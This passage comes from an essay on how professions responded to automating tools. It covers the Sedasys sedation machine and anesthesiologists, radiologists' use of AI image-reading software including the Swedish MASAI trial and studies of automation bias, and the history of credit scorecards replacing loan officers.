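FDA staff refused approval anyway in February 2010. They cited the cases of deep sedation and objected that Ethicon had not tested whether its training would prepare nurses to handle them. Regulators in Europe and Canada approved the machine that May. Ethicon appealed the FDA's refusal and won the right to a hearing, but withdrew the appeal in November 2011, two weeks before the hearing date, according to a second FDA notice.

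The FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013, but only for minimal to moderate sedation during colonoscopy and upper endoscopy, in adults who were healthy or had mild illness. Users had to complete training developed by independent anesthesia experts, and an anesthesia professional had to be on site and immediately available to help.

The Americus Times-Recorder's *Sedation device could replace doctors* (2015) reports that Johnson & Johnson won approval partly by agreeing to limit the machine to simple screenings in healthy patients. But Ethicon's original application already included those limits. The company's important concessions were the new training and having an anesthesia professional on site.

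### Safety and income

The American Society of Anesthesiologists supported the FDA's 2010 rejection of Sedasys. *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarizes the objections in the society's letter to the FDA: too little safety data, limits in how the machine measured oxygen and carbon dioxide, and its inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness.

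Karen Sibert, an anesthesiologist in Los Angeles, made the safety case more fully in *Sedasys for anesthesia* (Sibert, 2013). She asked who in the room could keep a patient's airway open after the machine had detected low oxygen and stopped the drug. She also noted that giving extra oxygen, as the machine did, can hide a blocked airway by delaying the fall in blood oxygen. The machine's breathing and carbon dioxide sensors partly address this problem. She doubted that a busy clinic would stop and call for help when a patient with sleep apnoea had been scheduled by mistake. Sibert did not oppose automation, and she thought it shortsighted of anesthesiologists to insist on giving all sedation themselves.

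Anesthesiologists also had a financial interest at stake. *Robots vs. Anesthesiologists* (Kaplan, 2013) reproduces part of a Wall Street Journal article that described colonoscopy sedation as a big source of income for anesthesiologists and put spending on it at more than $1 billion a year. Johnson & Johnson had paid for the study that produced that estimate. Sibert wrote that the society was monitoring the machine's "future economic effect on the profession of anesthesiology". The American Association of Nurse Anesthetists, whose members also earn money from giving propofol, said that hands-on care remained the safest option.

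This financial interest doesn't make the safety arguments wrong. They were specific, and FDA reviewers, who had no sedation fees to lose, shared the central one. But the society's change of position had more to do with politics than evidence. The Americus Times-Recorder reports that the society gave up its outright opposition once approval looked certain and pushed for restrictive guidelines instead. Jeffrey Apfelbaum, who helped lead its committee on Sedasys, told the newspaper that he did not see the machine as a threat to the specialty.

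### Who would save money?

Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per procedure. Robohub's *Sedasys, a robotic anesthesiologist* (2013) puts the cost of an anesthesiologist at $600 to $2,000, so Engadget used the top of that range when it compared the machine's price with $2,000. Even at the bottom of the range, the machine saved at least $400 per procedure.

The savings that Ethicon's parent company advertised came from replacing anesthesiologists, so only a hospital that had been using them could save that money. To show that the machine was safe, Ethicon had compared it with nurse-administered midazolam, but for a hospital that already used midazolam, the machine was an extra expense.

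At ProMedica Toledo Hospital in Ohio, gastroenterologist Michael Basista usually sedated patients with midazolam because anesthesiologists were hard to get. With Sedasys, patients were ready to leave after about 15 minutes, and the hospital hoped to add two or three procedures to the usual 15 per room each day. The machine cost $150 to $200 per patient, so each extra procedure would have had to earn roughly $900 to $1,700 to cover the fees for all of that day's patients. Shorter nursing shifts in the recovery room would have lowered that figure, but it was far from clear that the investment would pay off.

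Payment rules may also have discouraged hospitals from adopting Sedasys. American anesthesiologists commonly bill the insurer separately from the hospital. Where they do, a hospital that replaced them with Sedasys would pay for the machine while the insurer kept most of the savings. *Case study*, a summary of the failure by the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, found that Sedasys was "not financially beneficial to most hospitals", but it attributes this to the machine's limitations and does not discuss payment rules. The payment explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

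### Why so few hospitals bought it

Ethicon launched the machine in October 2014 at the society's annual meeting. Four American hospitals were using it the following May, and AORN's *The Next-Generation Anesthesia Machines* reports five a little later. These figures partly reflect the company's decision to start slowly. The weak sales still need explaining, and they aren't evidence against the turf explanation.

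Limits on sedation depth are a stronger rival explanation for Sedasys's failure. By 2015, according to HealthLeaders' *Anesthesia Meets Automation* (2015), more patients and gastroenterologists were choosing deep sedation, which the FDA had not approved Sedasys to provide. Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, attribute the failure to this limit, to the machine's inability to raise the dose by itself, and to a dosing schedule too slow for quick upper endoscopies. The average procedure in Ethicon's early studies took less than seven minutes, so a three-minute starting dose was a considerable delay. The alarm also sounded readily. During one colonoscopy in Toledo, a nurse repeatedly had to tell a drowsy patient to breathe deeply before the beeping stopped.

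Mahmoud and Mason are anesthesiologists, and they do not mention their society's opposition or the rule about on-site staff. They write that the machine failed to satisfy patients and doctors, but the doctors in the trial liked it much better than midazolam. Both can be true if the disappointed users were comparing it with an anesthesiologist's deep sedation.

Johnson & Johnson's cost-cutting probably explains when it withdrew Sedasys better than why, since a company looking for savings would be unlikely to drop a machine that was selling well. In January 2016, the company announced that it would restructure its device business and cut about 3,000 jobs. Becker's ASC Review's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* links the withdrawal to that plan, but also cites an insider who said that sales had disappointed.

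The American government's summary blames both the society and the machine's design, and advises companies to develop such products with input from the experts whose approval they need. Sedasys had input from individual anesthesiologists but still did not win the profession's support. Randy Hickle, an anesthesiologist, came up with the concept, and Sibert notes that a prominent Stanford anesthesiologist chaired a panel that guided the machine's development.

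### Permission without the savings

The society clearly tried to stop Sedasys and later to restrict it. It is much less certain that its lobbying produced the on-site rule, since the FDA gave its own reasons and had upheld a similar principle on the propofol label. The profession influenced the approval through its expertise. The FDA used the society's scales to define which patients were eligible and how deeply they could be sedated, and it relied on anesthesia experts to design the training. *ASA Releases Guidance on Sedation Using SEDASYS System*, in Becker's ASC Review, reports that after approval the society issued recommendations for anesthesia directors at hospitals that were adopting such machines. A profession can therefore help decide how a rival tool may be used even if it cannot ban it.

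The on-site rule mattered most to clinics with no anesthesia staff, which might otherwise have had the most use for the machine. Suppose a clinic paid someone $1,500 a day (an invented figure) to be available. Over 15 procedures, that would add $100 to each and bring the cost of using Sedasys to between $250 and $300, still less than an anesthesiologist's usual fee. But once a qualified person is in the building, the clinic might as well have that person sedate the patients, more deeply than the machine was allowed to, and bill insurers for it. The machine remains legal, but the people it was meant to replace must be available while it runs. This resembles Abbott's case of one occupation working under another. Rules on who may audit AI companies could have a similar effect.

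The FDA offered a way to lift the restriction. Ethicon had to run a study of 7,430 patients in which an anesthesia professional needed to rescue a patient no more than once. Even one rescue would count as failure if poor training was to blame. In another study, of 866 patients, a single confirmed failure by staff to respond to an alarm would keep the restriction in place. If each of those patients set off one alarm and staff responded 99.9 percent of the time, the chance that they would respond to all 866 alarms would be only 42 percent. The FDA lists both studies as terminated.

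## Radiologists and AI image reading

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that within five years software would outperform radiologists at interpreting X-rays and other scans, although in the fuller quotation in Inside Story he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, radiologists are in demand and very well paid. Hospitals did buy the software, which doesn't require the typing that put doctors off the early diagnostic programs. But a radiologist nearly always makes the final decision, and software used this way can add surprisingly little, even if it reads images better than most radiologists do.

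### Ten years after the forecast

The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists in 2025, 55 percent more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 that year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites a government projection that radiology employment will grow 5 percent from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations. Hinton now admits that his job predictions were wrong, according to Bolt's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026).

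AI spread through the profession over the same period. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Radiology Today that by 2025 the FDA had cleared more than 700 tools, and that surveys suggested most American practices were using AI. Some tools just take over tedious work. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) describes a Mayo radiologist who helped develop software that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image.

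Gans, who was in the room when Hinton spoke in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction about the software from his advice about training, which was bad. The prediction was closer to correct, at least for some narrow tasks, because an algorithm published in 2019 later read chest X-rays more accurately than most of the radiologists in a large experiment.

Radiologists have also grown more willing to accept what the software finds. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced a tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the tool flagged at first, and 12 percent by the second year. They seem to have gained confidence in the tool as they used it, unlike the students in Dietvorst's experiments, who lost confidence in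 a model after seeing it perform.

Radiologists varied widely around this average, with some rejecting half of the flags and others almost none. More agreement with the flags does not necessarily mean more accuracy. The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them closely. Each radiologist read nearly twice as many of these scans per month, and patient mortality did not change, but mortality is a coarse measure of diagnostic accuracy.

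### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence that AI can improve image reading comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram, or breast X-ray. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard double reading or to reading supported by AI software. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas.

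*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The detection figures come from an earlier analysis, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarizes.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
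| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, from two readings per examination to about 1.1.

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They matter because screening missed them or they grew quickly afterward. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20 percent, so the system narrowly met their standard.

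Based on the published rates, the AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early helps a woman if the cancer would eventually have harmed her, but otherwise exposes her to needless treatment. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the European panel considers a sign of real benefit.

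Even on a cautious interpretation, the Swedish programme did at least as well with little more than half the image reading. It did so by giving the software authority to remove the second radiologist from low-scoring cases without anyone's prior approval. The trial didn't test the software without a radiologist, so its results don't show how much the remaining radiologist contributed.

### Why assistance did not help 227 radiologists

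*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested the more common arrangement, in which the software advises and the radiologist decides. The study recruited 227 professional radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists looked at chest X-rays of past patients and estimated the probability of various abnormalities. For some patients they also saw the probabilities given by an algorithm trained on 224,316 X-rays, and for some they saw the patient's clinical history, which the algorithm never had. Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the study used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

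The algorithm was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a common measure of accuracy, the chance of ranking an X-ray with the abnormality above one without it. A statistical formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' unaided estimates scored 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained information that the algorithm's predictions lacked. Showing the radiologists the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 percent. The algorithm's predictions made no significant difference to their accuracy and slowed them down by about 4 percent.

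Hostility to the machine can't explain this. Only 16 percent of participants thought the AI inaccurate, and when they saw its predictions they moved towards them, closing about 18 percent of the gap. The trouble lay in how they combined the two opinions. Agarwal and colleagues describe this in terms of odds, the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds before seeing it)

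The strength of the evidence is the factor by which the AI's prediction should multiply the odds of a condition. Someone who combined the information perfectly would have a weight of 1 on both the AI's prediction (b) and their own opinion (d). The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so they relied on the AI much less than on their own opinion. When a prediction should have multiplied the odds by six, they multiplied them by only about 1.6.

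Giving too little weight to the AI's predictions does not fully explain the result, because the radiologists would still have gained some accuracy. Instead, they became less accurate when the AI's prediction was uncertain, and also when they had been confident, before seeing it, that nothing was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists were counting some evidence twice.

In a hypothetical example, one patient in ten has a certain condition. A radiologist studies the X-ray and puts the chance at 70 percent, and then the AI gives 40 percent. The AI's figure should make the radiologist less confident, because both assessments are based on the same X-ray. If the condition were present, and visible enough for the radiologist to say 70 percent, the AI would normally have given a figure higher than 40. A radiologist who treats the AI as an independent second opinion will instead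 become more confident, because 40 percent is well above the usual one in ten. With the estimated weights, 70 percent becomes about 77. Treating the AI's opinion as independent pointed in the wrong direction like this in 22.5 percent of the assessments.

The AI helped radiologists on some X-rays and hurt them on others, and the two effects cancelled out. When the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, radiologists did better with its prediction than without it, but the AI alone did better still. When the AI was unsure, radiologists did better without it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who hasn't seen its prediction. One of them, Pranav Rajpurkar, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since urged such a "division of labor", according to *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*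 in Radiology Business.

No patient's treatment depended on the answers in the experiment, and the main results cover only two broad kinds of abnormality. But the participants were about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays, and paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference. Training might correct the errors. They differ from algorithm aversion as the laboratory studies describe it, since the radiologists neither disliked the tool nor refused to use it.

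### Three departments in one hospital

Radiologists at work can consider questions that the experiment did not cover, such as whether a flag is worth three minutes of their time. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent ten months in 2019 observing 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital. Three departments had AI tools, for lung cancer, breast cancer and children's bone age. In all three, radiologists formed an opinion before looking at the AI's result. The two disagreed in most of the cases observed in each department, and the tools did not show the reasons for their results.

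The lung radiologists, one of whom called the tool "mission-critical", took their disagreements with it seriously. They zoomed in on the marked spot, scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the scan, changed the contrast and compared earlier scans. They often changed their minds, and when they overruled the tool, they felt surer of their diagnosis than before.

The breast radiologists mostly glanced at the marks and dismissed them. Each assessed more than 100 patients a day, at under three minutes per patient, and years of unexplained marks on harmless tissue had convinced them that the tool wasn't worth their time. This is alert fatigue, and it arises easily in screening. Suppose that five women in 1,000 have cancer, and that a tool marks 90 percent of the cancers and 5 percent of the healthy women (hypothetical but plausible figures). A radiologist who reads 100 mammograms a day will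 see about five false alarms a day and one correct alarm about every two days. Langlotz, in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), also says that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because somebody has to sort true detections from false ones.

The bone-age radiologists had an easier task and still rarely changed their answers. They compared an X-ray of a child's hand with a textbook that shows one standard picture for each year of age. The tool gave ages such as "11 years 8 months", a precision that made no sense to them. When they disagreed with it, they could only recheck the same X-ray and textbook.

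All three groups worked for the same hospital and were positive about adopting AI, so neither general dislike of algorithms nor fear for the profession explains why only one of them engaged. Lebovitz and colleagues point to more practical differences, such as whether the tool reduced the radiologists' doubts, how much time they had, and whether their images were detailed enough to investigate a disagreement. A lung CT scan gives radiologists hundreds of views to check, compared with one for a hand X-ray. Nobody followed the patients for long enough to show that the breast radiologists were wrong to dismiss the marks, and ignoring them was sensible if most of them were worthless.

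### Does a human in the decision help?

Agarwal's result could be peculiar to chest X-rays, but a broader review supports it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well humans and an AI performed separately and together. In over 95 percent of the combinations, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice.

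On average, humans with AI outperformed humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large gain, but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the human or the AI. For a hospital that will never let software decide, the comparison with humans alone is the relevant one, and it shows that the tool helps. A hospital choosing whether to keep a human in the decision should look at the comparison with the better of the two.

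The effect of combining humans and AI depended on which performed better alone. When humans were better, the combination outperformed both, beating the humans by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations. One team ran the same experiment with different kinds of material. People distinguished fake hotel reviews from real ones with 55 percent accuracy, compared with 73 percent for the AI and 69 percent for people using the AI. People identified birds with 81 percent accuracy, compared with 73 percent for the AI and 90 percent for the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognizing when to trust the AI. If so, human review adds least where the AI is strongest, which is also where people are most tempted to rely on it.

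Explanations and confidence levels made no significant difference to the combined performance. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to win over the breast radiologists with explanations, although Lebovitz and colleagues recommend more interpretable tools.

The results varied greatly between experiments, and many participants were students or online workers. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports contrary evidence from a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Groups made up of doctors and AI models were more accurate than either doctors or models alone, because doctors and models made different errors. Pooling several opinions so that errors cancel differs from weighing a machine's opinion against one's own, and people seem to be much worse at the second. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues found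 had divided the task in advance between human and AI. These showed a small average gain over the better of the two, but there were far too few results to rely on.

### Automation bias in mammography

Radiologists can also trust a tool too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on a standard scale of suspicion. The AI suggested the correct rating for each of the first ten, but some of its later suggestions were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience did worse when the AI was wrong, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

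An eye-tracking study suggests how this happens. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer, the share of cancers the typical reader caught fell from 71 to 39 percent. Readers also spent less time looking at the cancers. So part of the problem is that readers who are told there is no cancer don't look long enough to find one.

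These experiments are good evidence that the danger is real, but they overstate its size in practice because they focus on cases where the AI is wrong. Anyone who gives the AI any weight will do worse on those cases, even someone who gives it exactly the right weight. A tool's value depends on its net effect across all cases. If a tool wrongly clears one cancer in ten, and readers' detection rate on those cancers falls by 32 percentage points, the overall loss is 3.2 points, which a gain of 3.6 points on the other nine tenths would offset. Detection rose in the Swedish trial, where the software's mistakes were as common as they are in real screening.

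Radiologists gave AI too little weight in Agarwal's study and too much in the mammography study. The tasks differed, and Agarwal's radiologists were given a probability while the mammography readers were given a verdict. But the two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a radiologist who moves a little towards every prediction, good or bad, will gain too little from the good ones and still lose something to the bad ones. Trusting all predictions more, or less, would not fix this, because the radiologist needs to know which ones to trust.

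### Who has the last word

Defenders of human review reply, with some justification, that it catches failures too rare or too local for a trial to reveal. If a fault in the Swedish software had hidden one extra cancer in every 10,000 women, it would have affected about five women in the trial's AI group, too few to notice among the roughly 80 interval cancers that group had anyway. A fault might also appear only with one hospital's scanners or patients, or only after a software update. Radiologists also know things about a patient that the image doesn't show, and this information improved their accuracy in Agarwal's experiment.

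But a reviewer catches such failures only by examining the image carefully, and the eye-tracking results suggest that a reassuring verdict from the AI discourages this. Reviewers may also lose the skill. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, warns that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to recognize the machine's mistakes. The reply is therefore a good argument for independent review, but a weak one for having a radiologist approve results already on the screen. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one way to keep the opinions independent, used in an earlier trial called ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This did better than the conventional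 arrangement, though it doesn't reduce the radiologists' initial reading.

Most hospitals have divided authority differently. The tools that the FDA approves usually support a radiologist, who remains responsible for the diagnosis. One breast radiologist told Lebovitz and colleagues that if something looked worrying, the AI's failure to mark it was no reason to skip a biopsy. That rule is defensible, but it meant that the tool could add work by marking something and could never save work by marking nothing. A survey would still have counted these radiologists as users, because the hospital had bought the tool and they opened its results for every patient. If staff must review every alert from an internal monitor, an AI company also risks adopting a tool that only adds work. In Sweden, a low score allowed the second radiologist to move on to other work, and much of the benefit came from that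 permission.

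## Credit scoring and the loan officer

Many American lenders approve or refuse loan applications on a score alone, while few hospitals let software interpret scans without further review. Most lenders rejected commercial scorecards for more than a decade after the first ones appeared in 1958. Scoring later took over much of the credit manager's work, mainly because lenders lost money on their own bad decisions and could order their staff to use scores.

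### Points, odds and a cutoff

A credit scorecard works much like the four-question hospital score, except that some answers count for more than others. Poon (2012), in *What Lenders See*, reproduces a sample card from a 1977 newsletter of Fair Isaac, the Californian company that made scorecards a business. A clerk might use it like this:

| Question | Applicant's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Years in job | 5 | 38 |
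| Finance company accounts | None | 22 |
| Department store accounts | One | 15 |
| Years at address | 5 | 38 |
| Bank account | Checking only | 28 |
| Monthly income | $900 | 47 |
| Worst rating on credit report | No bad marks | 16 |
| Credit inquiries in past six months | One | 10 |

The total is 214. A single bad mark on the credit report would cost this applicant 29 points.

Each score stands for odds, the number of borrowers who repay for every one who defaults. Fair Isaac usually set the scale so that 20 more points doubled the odds. On one scale from the 1970s, a score of 200 to 219 meant odds of about 10 to 1, and 220 to 239 meant 20 to 1. The expected default rate is

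1 ÷ (1 + odds)

so at 10 to 1, one borrower in 11 defaults, or 9 percent. With invented numbers of applicants, a lender's forecast might look like this:

| Score | Odds | Applicants | Expected defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180–199 | 5 to 1 | 300 | 50 | 16.7% |
| 200–219 | 10 to 1 | 286 | 26 | 9.1% |
| 220–239 | 20 to 1 | 210 | 10 | 4.8% |
| 240–259 | 40 to 1 | 123 | 3 | 2.4% |
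| 260–279 | 80 to 1 | 81 | 1 | 1.2% |

The lender then chooses a cutoff, the lowest score it will accept. A cutoff of 200 gives 700 loans and 40 defaults. A cutoff of 220 gives 414 loans and 14 defaults. If a good loan earns $60 and a default costs $900, the lender needs 15 good loans to pay for each bad one, so it should refuse everyone below 220. Of the 586 people it refuses, 510 would have repaid. They are 56 percent of all the applicants who would have repaid, a false positive rate that would be intolerable in a parole system but can be good business for a lender.

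### Fifty letters and one reply

Before credit scoring, lenders relied on people to judge applicants. Department stores began employing credit managers in the late 19th and early 20th centuries, according to Kiviat's *Credit Scoring in the United States* (2019). Josh Lauer, who wrote the history *Creditworthy*, explains in Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* that these managers tried to infer an applicant's personality and judged whether the person seemed organized, mature and responsible. Such impressions left plenty of room for prejudice. Managers also had rules of thumb. In 1951 the president of a retail credit association recommended a second look at anyone whose monthly payments would exceed a quarter of their income.

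A few firms developed scoring by themselves. The mail-order company Spiegel's reportedly had a manual system in the 1950s (Poon, 2007, *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*). William Fair and Earl Isaac, who had founded their company in 1956 to sell mathematical solutions to business problems, wrote to fifty of the country's largest lenders offering odds on their borrowers. The only reply came from a St. Louis subsidiary of American Investment, the fourth-largest finance company in the country. By 1969, seven regional scorecards covered the parent company's 800 offices.

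The card suited the clerks who had to use it. They had no calculators, so Fair Isaac made the scoring require only addition and tried to keep the list to ten or twelve questions. Customers heard the same questions as before. The heart attack score, by contrast, had required a calculator that no doctor wanted to carry.

Most lenders still saw little reason to buy a scoring system. Poon argues that defaults were a minor worry for them compared with the cost of staff, paperwork and chasing late payments. Experienced lenders also thought that a loan's success depended heavily on what they did after granting it, such as telephoning a late payer or renegotiating the terms, so a tool used only at the application stage seemed to cover little of the job. American Investment may have been an exception. Its president told the New York Times in 1961 that its loan write-offs were only slightly less than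 its net profit of $7.1 million, so a modest cut in bad debt would have raised profits noticeably.

Scorecards were also expensive, at about $32,000 each in 1976. One small-town bank reported in 1948 that it made 776 loans a year for a net profit of $6,819. Allowing for inflation, a scorecard would have cost such a bank about two years' profits. The bank would also have needed to keep detailed records of old loans, at a time when bankers were advising one another to throw paper away. A Chicago vice-president said that knowing trivial details about customers was little help once a borrower had left for California.

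An analyst who spent five years at Fair Isaac never saw the company express a scorecard's benefits in dollars. Instead, it rearranged the card so that clerks first added up the answers on the application form. They approved applicants with very high subtotals and refused those with very low ones, so the lender needed to buy a credit report, at $1.25, only for those in between. At that price, a $32,000 card paid for itself once the lender had avoided buying 25,600 reports. A chain of 800 offices could reach that number, but a bank making 776 loans a year would have needed decades. Small lenders therefore had a sound business reason to turn down the scorecard, whatever they thought of statistics.

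Pride in human judgment also played a part. Larry Rosenberger, a former chief executive of Fair Isaac, recalled that lending "had been done judgmentally for centuries" and that lenders doubted two outsiders could improve on it. Most of these lenders had never seen a scorecard make a mistake, so their resistance differed from the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found in people who had seen an algorithm err.

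### An order from head office

Scorecards sold best to executives who wanted control over distant branches. Loan officers could each interpret a written credit policy or an instruction to cut losses differently, but a cutoff score of 220 meant the same thing in every office, and head office could raise or lower it at will. Poon thinks this control mattered more than saving labour. Scoring moved authority from the loan officer who met the borrower to the executive who set the cutoff and the analysts who chose the points.

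Credit managers had their own associations, conferences and handbooks, but no law reserved lending decisions for them. Their employers could therefore redefine the job, whereas nobody could order a Kentucky judge to decide bail differently. Lenders also recorded each default as a loss in their own ledgers, and a company that let its staff override a good score bore any resulting loss.

In the 1980s, some lending decisions moved out of the branch. Fair Isaac had always built each scorecard from one lender's records, so the same person could be a good risk at one company and a poor risk at another. It now began to build scores from the files of credit bureaus, which collect repayment records from many lenders. Poon describes how banks used these scores to choose whom to send credit card offers. Nobody had applied yet, so loan officers had no one to interview. The bureau-based FICO score followed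 in 1989, and different lenders could then use the same score for a borrower.

Anti-discrimination law also encouraged lenders to adopt scoring, although Fair Isaac had fought the legislation. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 barred lenders from considering sex or marital status, and Congress soon added race, religion, national origin and age. William Fair told a Senate subcommittee that lenders should be free to use even race if it helped predict repayment. If Congress wanted more loans to go to women or Black applicants, he said, it should set an open target. He lost that argument, but the law favored scoring by making informal judgment risky. In 1976 the magazine Banking told banks with many consumer loans to start scoring "fast, and well", because subjective decisions invited lawsuits.

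The regulations also gave scoring a legal standing that a loan officer's judgment lacked. The Federal Reserve (2010) explains that lenders may use age as a predictive factor in a system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates applicants mechanically. Regulators also borrowed a test from employment law, under which a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group is suspect unless the lender can show that it relates to creditworthiness. A lender could defend a scorecard with statistics, but had little to analyse if it relied on an officer's impressions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended the provisions on this test in a 2026 final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, long after scoring had become standard.

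Mortgage lenders adopted scoring later. The San Francisco Fed's *Credit Scoring and Model Development and Maintenance* (2003) dates its common use in mortgages to the previous ten years. The change came from two companies that buy the loans, Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae. The San Francisco Fed's *Credit Scoring Overview* describes how Freddie Mac buys mortgages from lenders and packages them into securities for investors, and Fannie Mae does the same. In 1995 both companies adopted FICO scores and built them into automated underwriting software, which assesses mortgage applications by computer, so that lenders could check whether a loan met the companies' standards. A lender could still approve a loan that the software had not, but it then had to justify the loan by hand or risk being unable to sell it, so even loan officers who distrusted the software had to work within its standards.

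### Discretion and how banks watch it

Freddie Mac researchers compared the company's software with human underwriters in *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (Gates, Perry and Zorn, 2002). The software predicted defaults more accurately and could approve more borrowers, especially from groups that lenders had traditionally underserved. Freddie Mac had an interest in that result. The comparison also provides little evidence about applicants whom every lender had refused, because nobody can observe defaults on loans that were never made. Still, it counts against the idea that human underwriters are more lenient than software. Underwriters may refuse all unusual applicants if they cannot tell which ones are safe.

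In a later experiment, *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) worked with lenders who used an AI-based credit model. They randomly gave some lenders a slider for adjusting the model's output, and those lenders had better lending outcomes than the ones who received the output as it stood. In the laboratory, small adjustments had made people willing to use a model but had not improved its forecasts. These lenders could improve on their model, probably because they sometimes knew things about a customer that it did not. The two studies are compatible because the earlier one compared software with people working without it, while the lenders in this one started from the model's output.

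Banks have had to find out which of their loan officers' overrides of credit scores are worth keeping. They distinguish low-side overrides, in which an officer approves an applicant who scored below the cutoff, from high-side overrides, in which the officer refuses one who scored above it. The officer must typically record a reason from a fixed list, and a low-side override may need a senior colleague's approval. Managers limit the share of applications that staff may override and review the totals regularly. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, covered the tracking of overrides in its 1997 guidance on scoring models. Too many overrides can mean that staff are evading the bank's policy or that the model no longer fits the applicants.

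The bank can also use the log to test the officers' judgment. Suppose officers approve 60 applicants from the 180–199 group in the table, where one in six should default. If ten default, the officers have picked no better than the score. If only four do, the officers probably know something the score misses, because luck alone would produce four or fewer defaults only about one time in fifty. The bank should then look for what the officers' reasons had in common, and perhaps add a question to the scorecard.

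High-side overrides are much harder to judge because the bank never makes those loans and so never learns how many would have been repaid. A parole board similarly can't learn whether the prisoners it keeps would have reoffended. An officer could refuse good customers for years and still look prudent. To find out, the bank would have to make a random sample of these loans anyway and accept some losses.

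Reviewers also need to check who benefits from exceptions to the score cutoff. If officers approve white applicants who fall below it more often than Black applicants with the same scores, they bring back the discrimination that a common rule was supposed to limit. Kentucky judges did something similar when they departed from bail recommendations.

### What the objectors got right

Leaving race off a scorecard does not remove discrimination from the data behind it. According to a former Fair Isaac employee quoted by Poon, race by itself predicted repayment at the lender Household Finance, but added almost nothing once other facts about the borrower were included. But the records covered only people whom Household had accepted. If its staff had demanded more from Black applicants, those who got loans would have been unusually reliable, and the records would omit the good customers whom the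 staff had turned away. Analysts can estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, but largely from the records of accepted ones.

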